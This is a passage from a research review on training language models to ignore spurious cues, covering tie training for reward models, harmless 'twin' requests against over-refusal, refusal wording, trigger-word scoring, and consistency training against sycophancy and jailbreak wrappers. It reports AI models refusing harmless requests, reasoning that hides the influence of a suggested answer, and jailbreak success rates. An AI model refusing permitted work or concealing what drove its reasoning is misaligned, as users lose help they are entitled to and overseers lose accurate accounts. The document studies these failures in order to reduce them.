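The weak point is that the preference label for A′ and B comes from the reward model itself, which compares them at equal length. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between equally long answers reflects their content. But reward models also give higher scores to features such as jargon. If B beats A′ only because it contains more jargon, the method adds a jargon bias to the training data while correcting the length bias.

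### Editing the qualities that matter

CROME, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, uses a list of qualities that make an answer good instead of a list of spurious cues. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generates five such qualities, including accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. A filter then keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

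Srivastava and colleagues place the original and rewritten answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, to cancel side effects of these edits such as changes in length. Neither answer addresses that question, so a clearer rewrite gets no credit for its clarity or any added length.

The CROME paper tests CROME against its own rerun of the borrowing method on about 60,000 comparisons, with augmented training sets of similar size. This table shows RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together and pick one.

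| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Borrowed answers | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| CROME | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Most of CROME's lead comes from safety and reasoning. The rerun also suggests that the effect of borrowing depends on the data. The average gain was 1.3 points instead of 3.5, and the pattern across categories reversed, with the safety score falling and the reasoning score rising.

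CROME's reward model also selected better answers. When each model picked the best of 32 sampled answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and the borrowing method's in 22%, and called the rest ties. On harmful prompts, the selected answers were harmful 39.4% of the time with CROME, 41.7% with borrowing and 42.1% with the ordinary model.

### Tests on cues that nobody named

reWordBench tests reward models on altered copies of RewardBench. The alterations should not change which answer is better. They include putting spaces around punctuation, appending a random Twitter handle, translating the text into Spanish and back, and adding the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its published description and did not train CROME on any of the alterations. In the pairwise version, CROME came out ahead on 21 of the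 23 they tested.

The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

| Type of model | Reward model | Original text | Altered text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers together | Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21.3 |
| | Borrowed answers | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| | CROME | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 |
| Scores each answer separately | Ordinary | 79.1% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
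| | Borrowed answers | 83.5% | 65.7% | 17.8 |
| | CROME | 85.5% | 69.8% | 15.7 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that augmentation can reduce sensitivity to cues nobody edited, but the effect is smaller than the accuracy on altered text suggests. In the pairwise version, CROME leads the borrowing method by 8.0 points on altered text, but it already leads by 5.3 points on the original text. The drop in accuracy from original to altered text is a better measure of sensitivity, and CROME's drop is only 2 to 3 points smaller than borrowing's. Among models that score answers separately, borrowing did not reduce the drop at all. The comparison is rough because some alterations apply only to code, arithmetic or safety questions. Many alterations, such as typing errors, also test whether a model can read damaged text, which is different from ignoring a cue that used to predict the winner.

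Ties helped more in CROME than they did for Liu and colleagues. Every version of CROME with any kind of tie was more robust than the version with quality edits alone. The best version on reWordBench rewrote the losing answer to match the content of the winning one, kept the loser's style, and labelled the two a tie, without using unrelated questions.

The results also depend on which model writes the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, CROME's lead over borrowing fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points on altered text. Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on cues very different from those that vary in its training pairs.

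### Why more preference data does not remove a cue

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains why preference training relies on spurious cues even with unlimited data. The analysis uses a log-linear policy, a simplified chatbot that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and chooses answers with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For this policy, DPO reduces to fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear score.

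For one core feature and one cue, let Δc and Δs be the differences between the preferred and the rejected answer. Let μc and μs be their averages, and let Σcc, Σss and Σcs be the averages of Δc², Δs² and ΔcΔs. If score differences stay small, training changes the two weights by amounts θc and θs that satisfy

Σcc θc + Σcs θs = 2μc/β,

Σcs θc + Σss θs = 2μs/β,

where β sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. The solution for the cue is

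θs = (2/β) · (Σcc μs − Σcs μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σcs²).

The cue can acquire a weight in two ways. The first is a mean difference, as when preferred answers are longer on average. With β, Σcc and Σss equal to 1, μc = 0.1, μs = 0.08 and no correlation, the cue gets a weight of 0.16. The second is leakage through correlation with the core feature. If μs is instead zero and Σcs is 0.5, the cue gets a weight of −0.13. Balancing a cue between winners and losers is therefore not always enough to remove its weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, acknowledges that its method cancels the mean difference but not the leakage.

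Under the theorem, either condition "generically" produces a nonzero weight, but there are exceptions. In the example with μs = 0.08, a Σcs of 0.8 makes the two effects cancel, so the weight is zero. This happens when people judge only by the core feature, the model measures that feature exactly, and the cue merely varies in proportion to it, so correlation alone is then harmless. The cue gains weight in this case only if it carries information about the preference that the model's core features do not. Kaushik and colleagues found this condition for film reviews, and it probably holds for real reward models, which also measure quality imperfectly.

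More data from the same source only makes the estimates of these weights more precise. In a test with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with reversed cues stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%.

### How a tie changes the weights

In the ideal tie, two answers have identical core features and different cues. Moya and colleagues add each tie to the training data with a randomly chosen winner, so the DPO loss itself stays the same. Let the vector d be the difference in cues and let the margin m = β θs·d be the model's preference for the first answer. Averaged over both labels, the loss is the one given earlier for a tie:

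ℓ = −½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

Its gradient with respect to the core weights is zero, because the core features of the two answers cancel. With respect to the cue weights it is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which shrinks the margin. The factor ½ tanh(m/2) is 0.12 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.38 at a margin of 2, and it never exceeds 0.5. At a margin of zero the factor is zero, so a tie between two answers the model already scores equally has no effect on average, even if the answers look very different. For example, if a model favours new buildings and large lobbies equally, a tie between a newer hotel and one with a larger lobby reduces neither preference.

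Training on ties therefore stops by itself. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the paper's companion post, contrasts ties with pairs in which the answer with more of the cue is worse and always loses. Such pairs reduce the weight faster but can overshoot, as happened in the five-bias study.

A moderate number of ties shrinks a cue's weight without removing it. Suppose a share α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons, in which the cue has an average squared difference of λ, and the rest are ties, in which it is σ². In the simplest case, ties reduce the weight to at most

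αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size. If σ² is five times λ, making 10% of the data ties cuts the weight to 64%, and 25% cuts it to 38%. The weight reaches zero only if all the data consists of ties, and then the model learns nothing about quality.

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determine which hotel is better. Other details, such as building age and lobby size, correlate with quality in the training data but do not affect it.

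| Training data | Details follow quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ strongly in the details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties improved accuracy under both shifts without reducing accuracy on the original distribution. However, a model that ignored the details would do equally well in the last two columns. The higher score on reversed details may mean the model learned a slight preference for worse-looking hotels.

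### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties are worth training on. They measure reliance as E, the average squared contribution of the cues to score differences in ordinary comparisons. Adding one tie to N comparisons lowers E by approximately

A = (β/2N) · tanh(m/2) · ⟨∇E, K⁻¹d⟩.

The matrix K measures how strongly the ordinary data resists a change in the cue weights once the core weights have readjusted. The last factor determines whether the tie reduces the model's current reliance on the cue. If that factor and the margin have opposite signs, A is negative and the tie increases reliance.

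For example, suppose a model gives newness a weight of 3 and lobby size a weight of 1. A tie compares a hotel that is one unit newer with one whose lobby is one unit larger. The model scores the newer hotel 2 points higher, and training narrows this gap by lowering the weight on newness and raising the weight on lobby size. If lobby size closely follows the core features, the core weights can fall to compensate, so raising the lobby weight barely increases the loss on ordinary comparisons. The weights on newness and lobby size might move to 2.9 and 1.5. The gap shrinks to 1.4, but the sum of the squared weights, which measures total reliance on the two cues if they are independent and equally variable, rises from 10 to 10.7.

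In a log-linear simulation, the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8% of cases, and every tie it predicted would raise reliance did so. But computing A for a large model takes a lot of compute and requires an estimate of the curvature. A rule that needs less compute is to train an ordinary model first and pick the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the differences d follow a normal distribution with the same shape as the cue differences in ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), so this is the best rule that uses margins alone.

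The language-model tests used a new hotel dataset and a task in which a safe answer usually contains more blue diamond emojis than an unsafe one. In a typical hotel tie, both copies describe the same Holiday Inn Express at $101 a night with 4.5 stars. In one copy, the building is 19 years old and the hotel has 130 employees, while in the other, the building is 41 years old and the hotel has 46 employees. An emoji tie pairs a safe answer containing blue diamonds with a copy that has them removed.

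| Test | Ties with the largest margins | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

Selection therefore reduced the number of ties needed by between a third and two thirds. With 500 ties, accuracy on reversed cues was 92.1% for selected hotel ties and 74.6% for random ones. For emojis, it was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. This time accuracy was about as high when the hotel details were unrelated to quality (92.9%), so there was no sign of a reversed preference. Selection reduces only training time, because somebody still has to write and score all 2,000 ties in the pool.

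Ties worked less well when added to a finished model than when included from the start of training. Training from the start with all the hotel ties gave an average squared margin of 0.48 on new ties, compared with 27.4 without ties. When the researchers instead continued training the finished model on the same data, this average rose to 32.8, even though accuracy improved. *Selective Tie Learning* warns that higher accuracy alone does not show that a model has stopped using a cue.

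### When tied answers are not equally good

The theory assumes a log-linear policy and an editor that doesn't change quality. The neural experiments suggest that the first assumption is not essential, but the second is harder to relax, because training on a tie whose edit changes quality also shifts the core weights. The experiments avoid this problem because the benchmark stipulates that details such as a hotel's age and staff numbers don't matter, although real travellers may well prefer a newer hotel with more staff.

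Ties chosen by human raters can preserve the raters' own bias. Suppose a rater sees quality as c + bs, where s is length and b is the rater's bias towards it. Two answers then look equally good to the rater when Δc = −bΔs, so the longer one is actually worse. The model's margin on such a pair is β(θs − bθc)Δs, which is zero when θs = bθc. Training on these ties would therefore teach the model the rater's bias instead of indifference to length. In reply to a reader's objection, the post on tie training accepts that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available. It adds that ties chosen by a careful judge can still reduce reliance on cues that fool a careless one.

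Researchers disagree about whether the theory covers ties between off-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues treat both answers as having almost no relevant quality under the unrelated question, so only cues differ. *Selective Tie Learning* excludes the borrowed ties of Liu and colleagues because answers to different prompts generally differ in core content too. A simpler worry is that a neural network could learn to score all off-topic answers equally and still favour length among on-topic ones. This would explain why the borrowed ties improved the chatbots so little.

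The post argues that ties can reduce reliance on cues nobody has named, as long as the tied answers differ in them. It suggests letting raters mark two answers as equally good, which its authors believe some companies already do before discarding the pairs. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so such ties could cover far more cues than deliberate edits. But the hotel and emoji experiments do not test this claim, because their ties varied only cues that the researchers had chosen, and the tests changed those same cues.

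## Harmless twins of harmful requests in refusal training

Ties suit preference data because two answers to a question can be equally good. Labels in refusal training are clearer, since the model should either help or decline. Researchers can therefore build label-changing pairs by matching a harmful request, which is paired with a refusal, to a harmless twin that shares most of its wording but is paired with a helpful answer. The shared wording then no longer predicts a refusal, so it should stop triggering refusals.

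### How refusal spreads to harmless wording

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o write the twins. GPT-4o first listed the harmless events in a harmful request, then removed the harm with as few changes as possible while keeping all of those events. They then gave the twin to GPT-4o as an ordinary request and restarted the process if it refused to answer. In the earlier filing-cabinet example, the twin asks how to retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

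GPT-4o also produced three rewrites of each twin, at increasing distances from the original. Xue and colleagues then measured how often a safety-trained Llama 3 model refused each version. In the training objective given earlier, α = 1 means training on refusals alone, and α = 0.2 gives most of the weight to harmless requests.

| Version of the harmless request | Filing-cabinet example | Before safety training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
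|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | Access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in new words | The same, as a request to describe the procedure | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | The same, without "legally" | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | Safely obtain documents from an office | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse nearly everything. In the mixed setting, it refused less often as requests became less similar to the harmful original. Rewording alone made almost no difference, so refusals depended on the content of the request, such as the office and its documents, and not simply on memorised strings of words.

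Two studies trace this spread to the way training updates a model. As Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, refusal rates for harmful requests and for harmless lookalikes rise together during training, because an update on one kind strongly affects the other. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why this happens even when the training data contains lookalikes with helpful answers. For a harmless request x, let

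m = ln p(refusal | x) − ln p(helpful answer | x)

measure the model's preference for refusing. A small training step on harmful requests changes m by approximately

η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ḡ is the average gradient of the loss on harmful requests, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that training on x would produce with a refusal or a helpful answer as the target. If ḡ resembles g_refuse more than g_help, every step on harmful data makes the model more likely to refuse x. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals of different harmful requests read much alike, so their gradients point in similar directions and accumulate, while the gradients for helpful answers are more scattered. Lookalikes in the training data therefore have to work against a steady push in the other direction.

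### Twins compared with ordinary harmless data

Xue and colleagues next used the twins as training data. They started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which answers most harmful requests, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In one run they added about 22,000 general instructions from the standard Alpaca dataset, and in the other they added 248 twins. The table gives refusal rates on five sets of harmless requests. It also gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

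| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General chat (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
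| Mean refusal of harmless requests | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| Mean attack success | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The twins cut mean refusal of harmless requests by 61 points and raised attack success by about 4. The paper somewhat overstates this result. It says the twins brought refusals below their level before safety training, but its own figures show refusals above that level on all five benchmarks. The "Avg" column is supposed to average the two means but adds them, so the 32.90 reported for the twins is 28.54 plus 4.36.

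Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method counts a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal, and it misses refusals that politely change the subject.

The comparison with general instructions probably exaggerates the advantage of twins. A model that had only learned refusal triggers should still solve school mathematics problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. The model trained with general instructions refused 96% of them, which suggests that it refuses almost everything. Lu, Xu and colleagues used a similar method, training Llama 3 8B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals, and their model refused 41% of the hard OR-Bench requests instead of 99.9%. The two studies started from different versions of the model and balanced the data differently, but general instructions can clearly do better than the table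 suggests.

A more informative comparison replaces the twins with their looser rewrites. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with the original twins to 54.6% when the rewrites dropped one detail and 60.3% when they dropped several, so the loosest rewrites did no better than the 22,000 general instructions. This is good evidence that the twins work because they are close to the harmful request, and that their quality matters more than their number. However, attack success on one benchmark fell from 8.0% with the original twins to 3.5% and 4.2% with the rewrites.

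In three other set-ups, replacing general instructions with twins also reduced refusals of harmless requests but made attacks succeed more often. With Qwen2.5, the mean refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 67.5% to 28.5%, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Xue and colleagues also trained Llama 2 by a method designed to resist attacks that supply the start of the model's reply, and refusals fell from 57.3% to 22.2% while attack success rose from 7.2% to 12.0%. Attack success rose most when they trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, from 2.8% to 13.3%, while refusals fell from 34.9% to 16.2%.

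The twins may also introduce a cue of their own. "Legally and securely" appears in the harmless request about the filing cabinet but not in the harmful one. If many twins contain such reassurances, a model can learn to help whenever it sees them, just as inference models learned from editors' habit of adding "not". Harmful requests with reassuring wording would then be harder to catch. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that screens requests for a chatbot, would face the same problem. Its developers applied the same idea on a much larger scale, drawing on a pool of 155,769 harmless twins. They argue that intent is the only thing left for the classifier to use, which is true only if the rewriting leaves no other trace.

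### Transfer to other harmless requests

The twins helped much more on some of the five benchmarks than on others. Refusals of school mathematics and database questions almost disappeared, probably because the twins mainly stopped the model from refusing everything. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" are easy to separate from harm in database queries because their meaning there is clearly innocent, but that can't explain the equally large gain on mathematics.

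Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a better test of transfer, since they contain many triggers outside the 248 pairs. The model's refusal rates on these requests were 56% and 59%, much lower than the 96% and 99.9% after training with general instructions. The benefit therefore extends past the edited requests, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless ones. After training with the twins, Qwen2.5 still refused 75% of the requests in the harmless half of JailbreakBench.

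Lu, Xu and colleagues tested transfer more cleanly, though their harmless lookalikes were not twins of the harmful training requests. They trained models with and without 250 extra requests from XSTest, a hand-written set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The table shows how often two models answered harmless requests from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Requests | How its authors made them | Llama 3 8B: without, with lookalikes | Qwen2.5-7B: without, with lookalikes |
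|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (also in the training data) | 250 | By hand | 79%, 84% | 66%, 74% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | GPT-4, from hand-written examples | 94%, 96% | 87%, 89% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | A language model, from toxic words | 59%, 59% | 34%, 53% |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4, with manual review | 89%, 87% | 87%, 85% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automatic prompt generator | 85%, 85% | 80%, 83% |

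Llama 3 and a smaller Qwen model did not improve on average across the four benchmarks outside the training data. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.5 points, almost entirely on OR-Bench. Llama 3 still refused 16% of the XSTest requests it had trained on. One reason may be that only 250 of the 21,250 examples were lookalikes.

Chen and colleagues used a larger share of lookalikes, mixing 100 of them with 200 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rose from 76% to 92% on OKTest and from 72% to 88% on CoCoNot, both unseen in training. Gemma-7B's compliance rose less, from 64% to 75% on OKTest and from 77% to 81% on CoCoNot, and it fell on OR-Bench. The 200 ordinary requests also came with helpful answers, so they may account for some of the gains.

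Closely matched pairs do better in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains a model to refuse to advocate for something but still explain it. The two requests in each pair name the same event or institution and differ only in the task. Adding these pairs sharply lowered refusals of harmless requests near the boundary, including ones from outside the training distribution, while refusals of the targeted requests stayed high.

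The older benchmarks are no longer very informative about the strongest models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found the classic overrefusal sets close to saturated. Anthropic likewise reports very low overrefusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on topics that its usage policy covers.

Unnecessary refusals are harder to prevent in specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology research prompts, three frontier models refused more than half of the requests designed to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk. Separate classifiers also block some harmless requests, and adding twins to the chatbot's own training can't fix that. Anthropic says the classifiers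 around Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

### Cues in the wording of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the responses in the training data, whereas twins change the requests. A typical training refusal starts with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a rationale that explains the danger. Kim and Kim trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the responses to the harmful ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with requests from two benchmarks of harmless lookalikes and two of harmful requests.

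| Response to harmful training requests | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
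| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement helped a great deal but slightly reduced safety on one of the two harmful sets. In a separate test on four sets of harder, adversarial requests, responses with and without the statement were almost equally safe.

The opening "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as the apology, even though it contains no refusal, so repetition seems to matter more than wording. When every harmful request gets the same opening, the model can predict it from only a rough sign of danger. To predict an explanation of why counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use the details of the request. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the gradients from near-identical refusals accumulate.

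Kim and Kim tested whether models associate the stock statement with particular words, using the keywords "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five models, one for each keyword. In each model's training data, the statement appeared only in responses to the roughly 51 harmful requests that contained its keyword, and all other responses contained rationales alone. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per keyword.

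| Keyword in the harmless question | Rationale only | Statement attached to this keyword | Statement attached to another keyword (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

In every row, compliance was lowest for the model that had learned the statement with that keyword. The last column, calculated from the individual results, is the better comparison. It shows that most of the 24-point drop for "money" also occurred when the statement accompanied other keywords. The keyword-specific effect ranges from about 6 to 17 points, and the smallest differences amount to about three questions. Together, the five rows are still strong evidence because the requests and rationales were the same in every model.

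Unlike writing twins, changing the responses doesn't require anyone to identify triggers in advance. But the models trained on rationales alone still refused 29% of the XSTest questions and 40% of the OKTest ones. Naming the requested act reduced these rates to 20% and 28%. Developers could combine the two methods, since twins change the request in a training example and rationales change the response.

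### Finding triggers that nobody listed

Harmless twins can be built from a list of alarming words, but a model may react to words that aren't on the list. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches for these words by hiding each word of a harmful request in turn and measuring how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the words with the largest effect. The method can't tell a spurious cue from a core feature, since hiding the word that expresses the harmful intent also changes the probability of refusal. It relies on GPT-4o to find an innocent context for each word.

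Liu, Sun and colleagues also found that the formatting markers around a user's request can trigger refusal, though no word list would contain them. When they removed the markers, safety-trained models refused fewer harmful requests, even though the requests had not changed. During reinforcement learning, dependence on the markers grew first, over about 40 steps. Overrefusal then kept rising until about step 100, which they attribute to growing reliance on sensitive words. They report that their full method reduces overrefusal by more than 58%, but the twins are only part of that method, which also trains the model to refuse with the markers hidden.

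Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, score a whole vocabulary instead of individual requests. They first add a harmful word, such as "bomb", to the end of a request, and then a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". Subtracting the model's activations in the two cases leaves the effect of the harmful word. Averaging over 96 requests and 24 word pairs gives a direction μ, and pushing the activations along μ makes refusals more likely. The score of any word w is then

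score(w) = average over requests x of ⟨h(x + w) − h(x), μ̂⟩ / s,

where h is the activation just before the reply, μ̂ is μ scaled to length 1, and s is a standard deviation that sets the unit.

For Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words on 48 harmless requests that the model tends to refuse. They then tested 40 words on new requests. Words from the lowest-scoring 1% lowered refusals by 16.5 points on average, and words from the highest-scoring 1% raised them by 36.7 points. Across eight models, the rank correlation between the scores and the change in refusals ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

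Many of the strongest triggers are unsurprising, such as sexual terms and slurs. But "bomb" is only at the 97th percentile, so roughly 2,000 words push Qwen3.5-4B harder towards refusal. Intuition was a worse guide to which words reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues picked 24 words that they expected to have this effect, including words that suggest an educational or professional purpose. None of their six categories reduced refusals, but words for literary styles did. Somebody who wrote twins from intuition alone would miss many of the cues that affect refusals.

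However, the word rankings differ between models. The other seven models' rankings have correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, and only 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight models. Rankings also depend on the requests used for scoring. When Zhang and colleagues used harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B normally answers, "proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high, but adding them to other requests did not change refusals.

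Looking only at single words also misses triggers that are longer phrases. Deleting a phrase such as "what steps" from refused harmless requests lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. This supports Xue and colleagues' claim that ordinary phrases for asking for help can become triggers, though deleting a phrase also changes the request.

To test the scores on natural wording, Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring word in refused harmless requests with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced an unimportant word. But one independent language-model judge accepted only 33% of the edited requests as still asking for the same thing, and another accepted 53%. On the edits that both judges accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points.

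Zhang and colleagues suggest using such scores to choose safety-training data, but they did not train a model this way. In their experiments, replacing the trigger word in harmful requests lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, so some correct refusals depend on the same cues as the mistaken ones. If training on twins stops the model relying on those cues before it has learned to recognise harmful intent, it will probably answer more harmful requests. This may partly explain why attack success rose in every set-up that Xue and colleagues tried.

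## Training models to ignore suggested answers and jailbreak wrappers

A cue in a prompt can change a model's answer even though the request stays the same. For example, a user may mention which answer they favour, or hide a harmful request inside a role-play. Consistency training takes the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue and trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present. Unlike with harmless twins, developers don't have to write the right response to each prompt. This is CDA with label-preserving pairs, where the edit adds a cue and the label is the model's answer to the original prompt. The matched demographic prompts described earlier are meant to produce the same kind of invariance for race and gender.

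### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

The output version comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to correct a fault in step-by-step reasoning, where a model often argues for a wrong answer that the prompt favours without mentioning the prompt's influence. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo gives two arguments that each look sensible on their own. It reasons that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when the prompt favours another option, it argues that the oil breaks down and increases them.

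The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue.
2. Record its reasoning and its answer.
3. Add a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, choosing the option at random.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the edited question.

Because the third step chooses the suggested answer at random, the suggestion carries no information about which answer is correct. If the user always suggested a wrong answer, the suggestion would be evidence against that option, and the model could learn to reject whatever the user favours. The reward models in the five-bias study learned a similar negative bias.

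Each training pair matches a prompt containing a suggested answer with a target response the model wrote itself. Nobody has to know the correct answers, so the targets include the model's mistakes. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, which appeared at different places in the prompt. They trained a control model on its own answers to questions without a suggestion.

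### Transfer to other kinds of bias

Chua and colleagues tested the model on new question sets with the trained cue and eight others. Their measure is the biased reasoning rate,

P(a given wrong answer | the cue favours it) − P(the same answer | no cue).

For the two cues that do not favour a fixed wrong answer, the rate is the share of answers that change when the user asks "Are you sure?" or when two responses swap places.

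| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
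| Examples in which good bets always pay off | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| A wrong answer already placed in the model's reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two responses that the model compares | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The rate fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the eight others. This meets the highest grade of generalization, since none of those eight appeared in training. However, the control accounts for 5 of the 16 points of the average fall, so training on the model's own answers explains part of the benefit.

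The transfer also has limits. Arguments for a wrong option kept most of their influence, perhaps because the model copies their flawed steps rather than only anchoring on an answer. The order of two responses influenced the model as much as before. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because order adds no text for the model to ignore. They also could not train against order directly, because two responses always come in some order, so there is no clean prompt to copy from.

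Rewording a question should not change the model's answer, but the training did not help with this either. Chua and colleagues gave the model ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much its answers varied. The variation rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, and by the same amount in the control. The model seems to have learned to discount many kinds of hints about the answer, but not irrelevant features in general.

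Varied edits helped, as they did for inference sentences. Training on a single wording of the suggestion reduced the average rate for untrained cues by 20%, compared with 37% for varied wordings.

Accuracy on questions without cues barely changed, at 62.9% before training, 61.5% after it and 61.1% in the control. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The right response in those tasks depends partly on the user's error, so a model that ignores the error gives a worse answer.

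### Copying the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that matches the model's internal state instead of its words. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The researchers record these numbers while the original model reads the clean prompt. They then train the model to produce similar numbers when it reads the prompt with the cue. The loss is

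average over t and l of ‖ h(t, l; prompt with cue) − h₀(t, l; clean prompt) ‖²,

where h is the residual stream at token t after layer l, and h₀ is the same quantity in the original model, which stays fixed.

The loss is averaged over only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In an example from a post by Irpan, Turner and colleagues, a prompt says that a math expert usually answers 5 and then asks "What is 2+2?" The loss compares the activations on the question but not on the sentence about the expert. Training on all positions was unstable, but the restriction weakens the method when a cue comes at the end of the prompt, because few or no shared tokens follow it.

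Before training, the researchers tested the idea by overwriting activations while the model ran. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, normally resisted a user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. When they replaced its activations on the prompt containing the suggestion with those from the clean prompt, it resisted 86% of the time. Training raised the rate to only 64%.

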